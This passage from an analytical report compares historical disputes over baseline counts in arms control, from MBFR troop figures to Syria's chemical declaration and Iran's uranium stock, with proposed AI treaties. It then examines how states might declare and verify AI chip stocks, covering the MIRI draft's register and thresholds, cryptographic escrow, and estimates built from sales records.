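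NATO wanted each side to come down to 700,000 troops, and in June 1978 the East accepted this on condition that the West accept Eastern figures. The Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 troops by the Eastern count, but more than 260,000 by the Western count. NATO would have to withdraw about 91,000, so the two sides' cuts would be similar under the Eastern figures, but the Pact's would be nearly three times as large as NATO's under the Western ones.

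Brady suggests that part of the gap came from different counting rules. The West counted everyone in army uniform as ground troops, while the East counted people doing jobs that ground forces normally did. A soldier in army uniform who worked on civilian construction might therefore be counted by the West but not by the East. When the two sides exchanged more detailed figures in March 1978, the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. The West then asked for figures for each division. The East refused, saying that the West was using the dispute to learn how the Pact organised its forces. It also said that the West could not promise that more detail would resolve anything. In 1980 both sides updated their figures, and the gap was still about 150,000.

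The East's suspicion was self-serving, but Western estimates did change. In 1973 the US Central Intelligence Agency and Defense Intelligence Agency raised their joint estimate of all Pact personnel in the area from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000, though their figure for ground troops rose by only 2,000. CIA and DIA (1973) listed the difficulty of assigning personnel to the correct service among the main weaknesses in the data. A few months later, CIA and DIA (1974) raised their estimate of Pact tanks from 15,500 to 16,000. A third set of figures came from published sources. In December 1976 the Dutch delegate told reporters that a well-known institute had put NATO's troops too high and the Pact's too low (Press, *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*, 1976).

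In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand for agreed figures before the first cuts. It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, after which both alliances would freeze their forces and accept inspections. The talks still ended in February 1989 without a treaty, so the count was not the only obstacle. Neither side had much reason to give up a figure that suited it. Brady explains that the US administration had entered the talks partly to resist pressure in Congress to bring troops home, and that the Soviet Union had joined in exchange for a separate conference on European security, which it wanted more. Christoph Bluth, a Cold War scholar who has used Eastern archives, finds that the Pact was trying to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces.

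### Soviet equipment moved beyond the Urals

New talks, on conventional armed forces in Europe (CFE), opened in March 1989 with even larger gaps. NATO had published its count the previous November. In January the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for the first time, which the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* described as an attempt to counter NATO's claim of overwhelming Eastern superiority. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the two counts together:

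| Equipment in Europe | NATO's count | Warsaw Pact's count |
|---|---|---|
| Pact tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 |
| NATO tanks | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Pact artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 |
| NATO artillery | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Pact combat aircraft | 8,250 | 7,876 |
| NATO combat aircraft | 3,977 | 7,130 |

The Pact reported more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated, so simple concealment can't explain the gap between the two sides' figures. It also credited NATO with almost twice as many tanks as NATO claimed, which reduced the Eastern advantage from about three to one to about two to one. Part of the difference came from how each side treated equipment in storage. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* included an outside estimate of 22,200 NATO main battle tanks, which fell between the two official figures. US officials nevertheless thought the Eastern data were "in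 the right ballpark" and hoped they would speed up the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

The negotiators of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe wrote common definitions, under which a battle tank weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres. They gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact the same ceiling of 20,000 tanks each, regardless of how many either side had at the start. Twenty-two governments signed the treaty on 19 November 1990, twenty months after the talks began.

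Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the starting count determined how much equipment each country had to destroy, and it covered only equipment that was between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains when the governments signed. The Soviet Union had reported about 41,500 tanks in that area in January 1989 but declared about 20,700 at signature. It had moved more than 16,000 tanks east of the Urals, along with tens of thousands of armoured vehicles and guns, and so did not have to destroy them. It was also withdrawing from Eastern Europe at the time and needed somewhere to put the equipment. The transfers broke no rule because the treaty had not yet been signed, but Western governments thought the transfers defeated much of its purpose.

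The Soviet Union also left about 3,700 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of its declared total because they belonged to coastal defence and naval infantry units. Some were in army divisions that it had recently transferred to the navy. The other signatories insisted that the treaty covered this equipment whichever service owned it. The United States delayed ratification, and the dispute slowed the START I negotiations. The dispute ended in June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to make equivalent cuts for the naval equipment and to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items it had moved beyond the Urals.

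### First declarations that inspectors disputed

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In its first report, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because separated plutonium records its own age. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so if r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is:

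t = ln(1 + r) ÷ 0.048 years

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year has passed, and 0.16 means about three. The samples implied that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it. The IAEA now knew the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. US intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

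In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that appeared in US satellite images and seemed to hold waste from earlier separation work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the samples they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. That October the United States and North Korea reached a deal that froze the reactor and postponed verifying the first report until most of the work on two replacement reactors was done. The freeze lasted eight years, but the deal collapsed before inspectors could verify the report, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

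Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States and Russia had estimated its stock at about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and Syria declared about 1,300. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014. The declaration could easily have seemed complete because it exceeded the outside estimate.

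In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a team to examine Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and the team found traces of undeclared chemicals and evidence of undeclared work. Syria amended its declaration many times. By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Syrian officials had said that many records no longer existed. The new government promised to cooperate, and in 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have had a role in the programme, compared with about two dozen that Syria had originally declared. Inspectors now had access, but more than a decade of war had damaged buildings and scattered staff.

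Governments reached the first agreement despite the dispute. They accepted Syria's unverified declaration because they wanted the chemicals out of a war zone quickly, and the operation removed a great deal of material. Afterwards they could not establish that Syria had no more. The agreement had no natural end, because each amendment to the declaration gave governments reason to suspect another omission.

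### How Iran's count was lost

Iran's stock of enriched uranium shows how a verified count can become unreliable. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The figure was precise because inspectors had been measuring the stock regularly and could use Iran's operating records to project it a few weeks forward.

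After the attacks, the calculation had several unknown terms:

present stock = last verified stock − amount destroyed or made unusable + amount produced since

Inspectors left Iran for their safety, and in July the country suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the ones where the enriched uranium had been. In September Iran and the agency agreed on steps towards resuming inspections. Iran abandoned that agreement in November, after the United Nations restored sanctions and the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium. That month the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the stock. It could still cite the June amount, 440.9 kilograms, but it could not confirm how much remained or where it was.

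If inspectors return, they would need a new declaration, measurements of whatever Iran shows them, and an explanation for any difference from the June figure, because they cannot simply resume the old records. If Iran showed them 300 kilograms and said that the rest lay under collapsed tunnels, the inspectors would have to recover the remaining material or find convincing evidence that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would face a similar problem in accounting for chips after a data centre was attacked or burned.

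The IAEA had already lost part of its baseline for Iran, which had stopped giving inspectors surveillance data on the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and removed the cameras in June 2022. The agency concluded that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. Centrifuges resemble chips more than uranium does, because factories make them in large numbers and they are easy to store away from the plants where inspectors would expect them.

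### Why an unsettled count blocks agreement

A dispute over a count is hardest to settle when an agreement uses that count to calculate each party's rights. MBFR is the clearest example, since the choice of figures changed the Pact's cut by more than 155,000 troops. The CFE negotiators had wider disagreements about equipment but avoided most of the problem by giving both sides the same ceiling. But equal ceilings work only if the parties will accept them. The United States and Japan would not have accepted them in 1921, and a country with five times as many AI chips as its rival might not either.

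A sceptic could argue that disputes over counting are usually symptoms of a deeper disagreement, and the history partly supports this. Navy General Board describes the argument over the Mutsu as a proxy for the three navies' relative power. In the MBFR talks, dropping the demand for agreed figures did not produce a treaty. When governments badly wanted a deal, as in 1990, they found common definitions within two years. North Korea and Syria are harder to explain this way, because governments reached agreements despite doubtful declarations, and the doubts then limited what those agreements could achieve. Political will can help negotiators reach a deal without a baseline, but it does not help inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea separated in 1989.

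States that refuse to supply figures can have a real need for secrecy, or can be using it as an excuse. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the transparency needed to show compliance may also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit. A total such as 805,000 troops helps an enemy little, but the West wanted a breakdown by division. Iran has the strongest case for secrecy. If it told inspectors where its uranium was and the information leaked, Israel or the United States could bomb the site. The INF parties disclosed where their missile bases were, but satellites had already found most of them, so the parties gave up less than a country would by revealing a stock its rivals could not locate.

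The risk of declaring AI chip stocks probably depends on how detailed the declaration is. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners often advertise them. A list of how many chips of each type are at each site would reveal more, including which sites an enemy should attack or sabotage first.

Announcing a count gives each party a reason to change its stock before the cut-off date. The best evidence is the equipment that the Soviet Union moved before signing the CFE Treaty. Britain's battlecruiser orders show that a party can gain even from ordering ships it never intends to build. But stocks can also grow for other reasons. In the late 1970s, the British defence secretary estimated in a parliamentary answer that the number of Warsaw Pact tanks in the MBFR area had risen by about 1,000 since 1973. He gave no motive, and the Soviet Union was modernising its forces anyway.

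If countries A and B announced in January that they would freeze their chip stocks at the level of the following December, both would have eleven months to buy as many chips as they could. Either could also place large orders and demand that the count include them, as Hughes counted half-built ships. Negotiators can avoid this by choosing a date that has already passed, as they did for the INF Treaty, but inspectors can then check the count only against records from that time.

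Errors in a first declaration tend to persist because correcting them is awkward. By 1980 the East had defended its MBFR figures for four years, and any large upward revision would have looked like an admission of lying. Syria did revise its declaration, and each revision made the earlier versions less credible. The INF parties corrected their mistakes before baseline inspections began. A chip agreement could likewise give parties several months to add forgotten chips without penalty. This would help honest governments more than dishonest ones, but it would at least remove one excuse if undeclared chips are found later.

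Those discoveries cause trouble long after the first count. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had two dozen Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty banned and that the Soviet Union had finished destroying the year before. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union said it had supplied them before signing the treaty, which would mean they did not count as its own. No one could tell from the missiles when it had handed them over. Similarly, investigators of a 2017 sarin attack in Syria found chemical signs linking the sarin to an ingredient from Syria's original stock. That evidence pointed to the government, but it could not by itself show whether someone had held back old material in 2013 or made more using the old process.

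The same ambiguity would affect chips. Suppose inspectors find 500 unlisted chips in a warehouse in B, and B says that a bankrupt company left them there before the freeze. If that is true, B's declaration was incomplete but it has bought nothing since. If it is false, B has broken the freeze and may have an unknown supplier. Inspectors can use the chips' model to work out the earliest date on which B could have bought them, but a manufacturer may sell the same model for years, and inspectors can't date chips by radioactive decay, as they could with North Korea's plutonium.

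### SALT I, a freeze without exchanged figures

SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is a counter-example because it limited missile launchers without stating how many each side had. In the agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building any more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. American satellites had counted about 1,600 Soviet launchers, including those under construction, and the Soviet Union knew that the United States had 1,054. For verification, the two countries relied on their own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre note, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers from them.

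The two sides could do without an exchange of figures because missile silos were large, fixed and slow to build. A satellite that missed a construction site one week could photograph it the next. The rule also concerned new construction, so each side had to recognise changes on the ground rather than prove a total. Neither side cared much about spare missiles, because a missile without a launcher was difficult to use. The agreement was due to last only five years, which limited the harm any mistake could do.

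The method worked less well for submarines, because they move and builders can partly hide them inside covered halls. The two sides therefore had to agree on a number. The Soviet Union said that it had 48 modern missile submarines in service or under construction, while American analysts put the number in the low forties. The higher figure favored the Soviet Union, because once it passed the starting level, it could build new submarine missiles only by retiring old ones. The negotiators settled on a starting level of 740 missiles. They also failed to agree on exactly what made a missile "heavy", and the Soviet Union later deployed one that American officials thought the agreement should have prevented.

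Even within the Soviet delegation, few people were allowed to know the figures. During the talks, a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. A method that required no declarations suited the Soviet government, but it could not support the agreement that followed. The US Congress had objected to the unequal launcher totals and asked for equal limits in future. Equal limits required a full count, including bombers and missiles with several warheads, and a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads its missile carries.

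SALT II needed an agreed data base, which the United States sought for years and the Soviet Union resisted. One dispute concerned 180 silos near the Ukrainian towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The Soviet Union said that some of them held single-warhead missiles, but they looked much like the silos for missiles with several warheads. The negotiators eventually counted all 180 as silos for missiles with several warheads, which were under stricter limits. They left another disputed weapon, the Soviet Backfire bomber, out of the total in return for a written promise to limit its production. When Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, the two governments declared 2,283 American launchers and bombers and 2,504 Soviet ones. Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries mostly kept to its limits until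 1986.

SALT I's approach suits things that satellites can see and that take long enough to build for the other side to notice. It might work for a freeze on new data centres above a certain size, especially if the freeze lasted only a few years and both governments already had similar estimates of what existed. It would not work for chips, because an operator can replace the processors inside a building without changing its outline. As with the missiles inside Soviet silos, the owner would have to declare its chips before anyone could agree on a limit.

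## What draft AI agreements would have states declare

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty with probably the most detailed published rules for declaring AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until someone knows how to do it safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP.

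The draft does not freeze or cut the number of chips each state holds, so a mistake in the starting count would not change any state's limit. But any chip missing from the count would go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They call the draft's figures best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

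### The register of chips

The rules apply to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Seventeen H100s stored in one warehouse would therefore count, even if they had never been used.

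Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find every such set of chips in its jurisdiction and bring it into a site declared to an international technical body. By the same deadline, it must give that body a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity, network links and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as the United States and Russia exchanged full data under New START.

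Governments would compile the register by requiring owners to report every set of chips above the threshold. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay in place if inspectors could secure and monitor it. Sets of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move to larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A state could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor.

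A state would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. This is stricter than the INF Treaty, which let a party report a missile's journey after it ended. Chips break far more often than missiles. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies that they were destroyed under supervision. Otherwise country B, from the earlier example, could report 10,000 chips as scrapped, repair them and use them elsewhere. Operators would have to store broken chips until an inspector was available, and the draft suggests that governments could buy these chips at a reduced price.

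Each state registers the chips in its own jurisdiction, including those rented by foreign companies. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Malaysia registers them.

### Deadlines by size of cluster

An appendix to the draft sets out a schedule for finding clusters and monitoring them, starting with the largest. On day 1, national officials and international inspectors would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. The table's last column gives the time that the smallest cluster in each size band would need for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, assuming half of peak 8-bit speed.

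| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest clusters in the band could finish a banned run started on the first day. Larger clusters in the same band could finish well before it. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, for example, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours, but the schedule allows ten days to find it. The draft partly addresses this by expecting governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

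Scher and colleagues expect officials to register most chips quickly, because a few very large clusters hold most of them. They base this on a statistical distribution fitted to data on AI supercomputers. Their expectation is reasonable for clusters whose owners are not hiding them, but data on known machines can't show how many chips a state has concealed.

The appendix's schedule conflicts with the draft's main text, which requires states to locate, list and consolidate every set of chips above the size threshold within 120 days. The appendix expects owners to have reported all their sets by day 100, but it allows two years to track down those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. If inspectors found an unlisted cluster of 50 chips in country B in the eighth month, B would have broken the treaty under the main text, but the search would still be on schedule under the appendix. Negotiators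 would have to choose one deadline, because a government accused of hiding chips would cite the later one.

Starting with the largest clusters lets inspectors concentrate on the sites that matter most. But it gives a dishonest state more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

The 16-chip line follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform:

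16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

Using 8-bit operations, 16 undeclared chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. With 16-bit operations, both times would double. Someone with these chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would find it impractical to train a banned model from scratch. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

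The registration threshold offers less assurance for existing models, because the draft limits their further training to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so a small company could break it without owning enough chips to appear on the register.

Scher and colleagues did not set the threshold lower because smaller sets of chips are harder to find and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They think the threshold might still have to fall to eight. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's governing council, approved it.

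Better training methods would also make the 16-chip line less effective. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the equivalent of today's line would be about five chips after one year and two after two. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training. If that restriction failed, states would have to keep registering chips that nobody had recorded at the start.

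### Small sets that later become large ones

The limit allows two standard servers with eight H100s each, but not three. A company with 63 offices could keep two servers in each and have 1,008 chips, none of them on the register. If it moved them into one building and linked them with fast connections, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days. At 16 chips per site, B could spread the 100,000 chips it is hiding over 6,250 sites.

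The draft bars states from splitting up existing sets to escape the rules, rotating small sets between sites to defeat monitoring, or joining them into a larger set without declaring it. It also counts chips working together over slow connections as one set, and restricts research into training methods that would make such arrangements more useful. But a company with two servers in each office might have bought them for ordinary local work. To show that the company had instead split up a larger set, inspectors would need to know where the chips were before the treaty, and the register would not include that information.

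Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every chip of this class, but left it out because they expected few to remain unaccounted for after states had listed the larger sets. They rely on reasonable efforts to monitor sales and on whistleblowers. Their expectation may be right for chips that people bought before anyone was considering a treaty. It is less likely to hold if governments spend a year negotiating over a published draft with a 16-chip threshold, because anyone who wants to avoid registration will know how few chips to keep in each place.

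Unrecorded small sets would also make it harder for inspectors who later find an undeclared cluster to tell whether its chips came from small sets that were legal at the start or from a smuggler who may have supplied other clusters. A state could reduce this problem by having owners report the serial numbers of chips in small sets while leaving the chips where they are. This would add paperwork for universities and small companies, but it would be much less disruptive than moving their servers.

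### Choosing what to count

Negotiators could count sites, clusters, chips or total computing capacity. Sites are the easiest to check, since inspectors can visit each one and satellites can image the larger ones. But one site may hold 20 chips and another 200,000.

A count of clusters is a better guide to who could carry out a large training run. But an operator can divide one cluster into two by changing the network, and reconnect them later. The draft partly avoids this problem by treating all the chips in one place as a set, however their owner has connected them.

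Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with a list, which makes chips the best unit for checking a declaration. They are less suitable for setting limits, because a state frozen at 200,000 chips could replace each with one several times faster and still comply.

Total capacity, usually measured in H100-equivalents, accounts for differences in speed between chips but not for other differences. The MIRI draft defines the unit by 16-bit speed, while the definition given earlier uses 8-bit speed. Both give the same result for most recent chips, which, like the H100, run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The next table compares the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, with the H20.

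| Specification | A100 (80 GB version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 312 | 148 |
| Peak 8-bit floating-point speed, trillion operations a second | Not supported | 296 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Speed of reading from memory, per second | 2 TB | 4 TB |
| Link to other chips in the same server, per second | 600 GB | 900 GB |
| H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | 0.32 | 0.15 |

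By the last row, 1,000 A100s are worth about 320 H100-equivalents and 1,000 H20s about 150, so the owner of the A100s seems to have about twice as much computing power. That is fair for training in 16-bit numbers. The advantage almost disappears when the H20 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, because it then reaches 296 trillion operations a second, while the A100 must still use 16-bit numbers at 312 trillion.

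The H20 can be the better chip for running a finished model. To produce each new word, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 reads twice as fast, so its owner may be able to serve more users despite having half as many H100-equivalents. An agreement on large-scale AI deployment would therefore need a different unit from an agreement on training.

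The draft's register also includes the network links between servers, because they affect what the chips can be used for and a total in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect them. A thousand H20s on ordinary office connections would be poorly suited to training a large model but could run models that answer separate questions from users. On a fast network, the same chips could do both.

Scher and colleagues chose speed because they think it matters more for training than memory or other features. They added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a model across many small sets of chips. The speed limit alone would let an owner keep 106 H20s, but the memory limit allows only 13. For A100s, the limits are 50 and 16. For chips like these, the 16-chip threshold works almost like a limit on the number of chips.

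Whichever unit negotiators choose for the limits, declarations should list chips by type and quantity. The parties could then recalculate every total if they later decided to give memory more weight. If a state declared only "200,000 H100-equivalents", nobody could convert that figure to a new unit, and inspectors would not know which chips to look for.

### What other proposals would require

Other researchers agree more on the need for a list of chips than on its contents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. The exception, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, relies more on controlling production and exports. Of the eight, only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

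Three of the proposals would require a licence or monitoring for chips whose combined computing speed exceeds a threshold. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets it at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10¹⁸ (about 1,000). A university with a cluster of 300 H100s would come under the first two schemes but not the third. A higher threshold makes it easier to compile a complete list because there are fewer clusters to find, but it leaves more chips outside the agreement.

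Koopmanschap and Barten leave the limits to the agreement, but hold that any hardware capable of breaking it must be under control. They expect most existing chips to enter the system through declarations when states join, and treat the search for hidden ones as a separate task. They consider only specialised AI chips and exclude the graphics cards in consumer computers, whereas the MIRI draft can include hardware adapted for AI. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, on which any agreed count between the two would depend.

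In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a report by Ben Harack and colleagues on verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the report includes a registry of chip locations, tracking of new production and inspections of chip factories, but no threshold for which chips to cover and no regular reports of how much computing power owners use. The comparison records only whether a proposal has a registry, so it does not show whether the Oxford registry would need serial numbers or network links, as the MIRI one does.

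*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how AI chips are used. States would report their large-scale uses, and inspectors would check that the reported models, data and code were the real ones, preferably without seeing their contents. Reporting would cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so most universities and small companies would have nothing to report.

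Suppose B reports that 10,000 chips at one site spent March training a particular model. Inspectors would check that the chips did that work, and that it accounted for all the computing the site could have done in March. These checks would reveal a secret run at a known site, which a register of hardware could not. But inspectors would still need a list of hardware, because they can't account for a site's computing without knowing which chips are there. Baker and colleagues make it a separate requirement to verify that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

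The proposals closest to the official US–China talks would require much less. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes September 2026 recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". None of the measures in the newspaper's account would require either country to declare chips or data centres, and neither government had publicly endorsed them.

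### Committing to a list without revealing it

A state might refuse to submit a full register because its rivals could use it to choose targets. Scher and colleagues intend some of this exposure. They want chips in fewer places partly because those places would be easier to disable if a state broke the treaty. A state that withdrew would also have to hand over or destroy all its covered chip clusters, which gives a state with doubts about the treaty a reason to leave some chips off the register.

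Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a partial solution for nuclear weapons in their 2019 paper *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. They had North Korea in mind because it was unlikely to give the United States a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations. In their scheme, a state commits to a full declaration at the outset but reveals it in stages. It cannot change the hidden parts without the other side noticing.

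The method uses hashes, the short codes that change if any part of a file changes. Suppose B keeps its 200,000 declared chips at three sites: 120,000 at the first, 60,000 at the second and 20,000 at the third, which belongs to the army. In a simple version of the scheme, B writes a full entry for each site, adds a long random number to each entry and computes a hash of the two together. It then hashes the three results into a single code:

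h₁ = hash(entry 1, random number 1), and likewise for h₂ and h₃

master code = hash(h₁, h₂, h₃)

B gives A only the master code, from which A learns nothing about the sites. Without the random numbers, A could guess an entry, such as 20,000 H100s at a certain army base, and check the guess by computing its hash.

Some months later, B reveals the first entry and its random number, along with h₂ and h₃. A computes h₁, combines it with the other two hashes and confirms that the result matches the master code. Inspectors then visit the site and count 120,000 chips. If the talks go well, B reveals the second site and later the third. If B had meanwhile changed the army site's entry from 20,000 chips to 15,000, its hash would no longer match. At the start, B can also include blank entries so that A can't tell how many sites there are.

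The scheme does not show that the list is complete. If B left out a fourth site with another 100,000 chips, the master code would look equally valid. But B has to commit to its list before it knows which sites A has found. If A's satellites have photographed the fourth site, A can ask B to reveal the entry for that location. B cannot add the site afterwards and claim it was always there, so it must either produce an entry that matches the master code or admit that its declaration was incomplete. Leaving out a site is therefore riskier for B the more it thinks A might know.

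Some limits, such as a freeze, need a total from the start. B could openly declare 200,000 chips and keep their locations secret, but A could not be sure the entries added up to 200,000 until B revealed the last one. If the talks broke down after the first inspection, A would have confirmed only 120,000 chips.

Chips also move and wear out much faster than nuclear sites change. If B revealed the army site's entry a year later, inspectors might find different chips there and be unable to tell whether the original entry had been true. B would have to commit to a new list at regular intervals, perhaps every 90 days to match the MIRI register, and to a record of every change in between. When B revealed a site, it would have to include the site's whole history.

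Gradual disclosure from escrow would suit a stage before the main MIRI treaty, but not the treaty itself, under which inspectors arrive at the largest data centres on the first day. Scher and colleagues outline a possible path to their treaty that starts with the United States and China exchanging confidential annual reports, including the locations and capacities of data centres. The two countries could put those reports in escrow and reveal them gradually. Neither would gain much by hiding its largest sites, which satellites can already see. Escrow would be more useful for smaller or military sites, but the other country is also least likely to have found these, so leaving them off the list would be less risky.

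## Counting chips from sales, trade and ownership records

Most companies that design AI chips publish their revenue, and customs offices record many of the shipments, so outsiders can estimate how many chips exist before any government declares its stock. They use a simple balance:

unaccounted remainder = chips produced − chips located − chips shown to be destroyed

In one small example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued the servers at the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Reporters have raised the possibility that these chips went to China in breach of US export controls, but that is unproven. Some could have been in a warehouse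 or on their way to a data centre, and the difference between the two counts can't show where they were.

Inspectors could do the same sum for a whole country. Suppose sales records suggest that country B has received 320,000 chips, inspectors have located 200,000, and B has shown that it destroyed 20,000. That leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. But if actual deliveries were 10 per cent lower, 32,000 of those chips never reached B. A modest error in the initial figure becomes a large error in the remainder, as inspectors found with uranium in South Africa.

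### Tracing most of the world's stock to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this balance worldwide. They start from 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

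They call the units chips, but their figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches their total. Their figure for China is stronger evidence. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had bought H20s equal to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, that is nearly 1.5 million H20s, already more than the 1.12 million they give for all chips owned by Chinese companies.

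An inspector who confused H100-equivalents with physical chips would look for the wrong number of chips. A remainder of a million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which count as roughly 2.5 each, or more than 6 million H20s.

The ownership data also do not show which country the chips are in, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the total. If a chip counts as located only when an inspector could visit it, about 17 million H100-equivalents remain unlocated, instead of 4.5 million. Governments could reduce that figure quickly by requiring the largest owners to report their sites, because those companies know where their own chips are. The 3.36 million whose owners nobody has listed would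 be harder to locate.

### How sales become a number of chips

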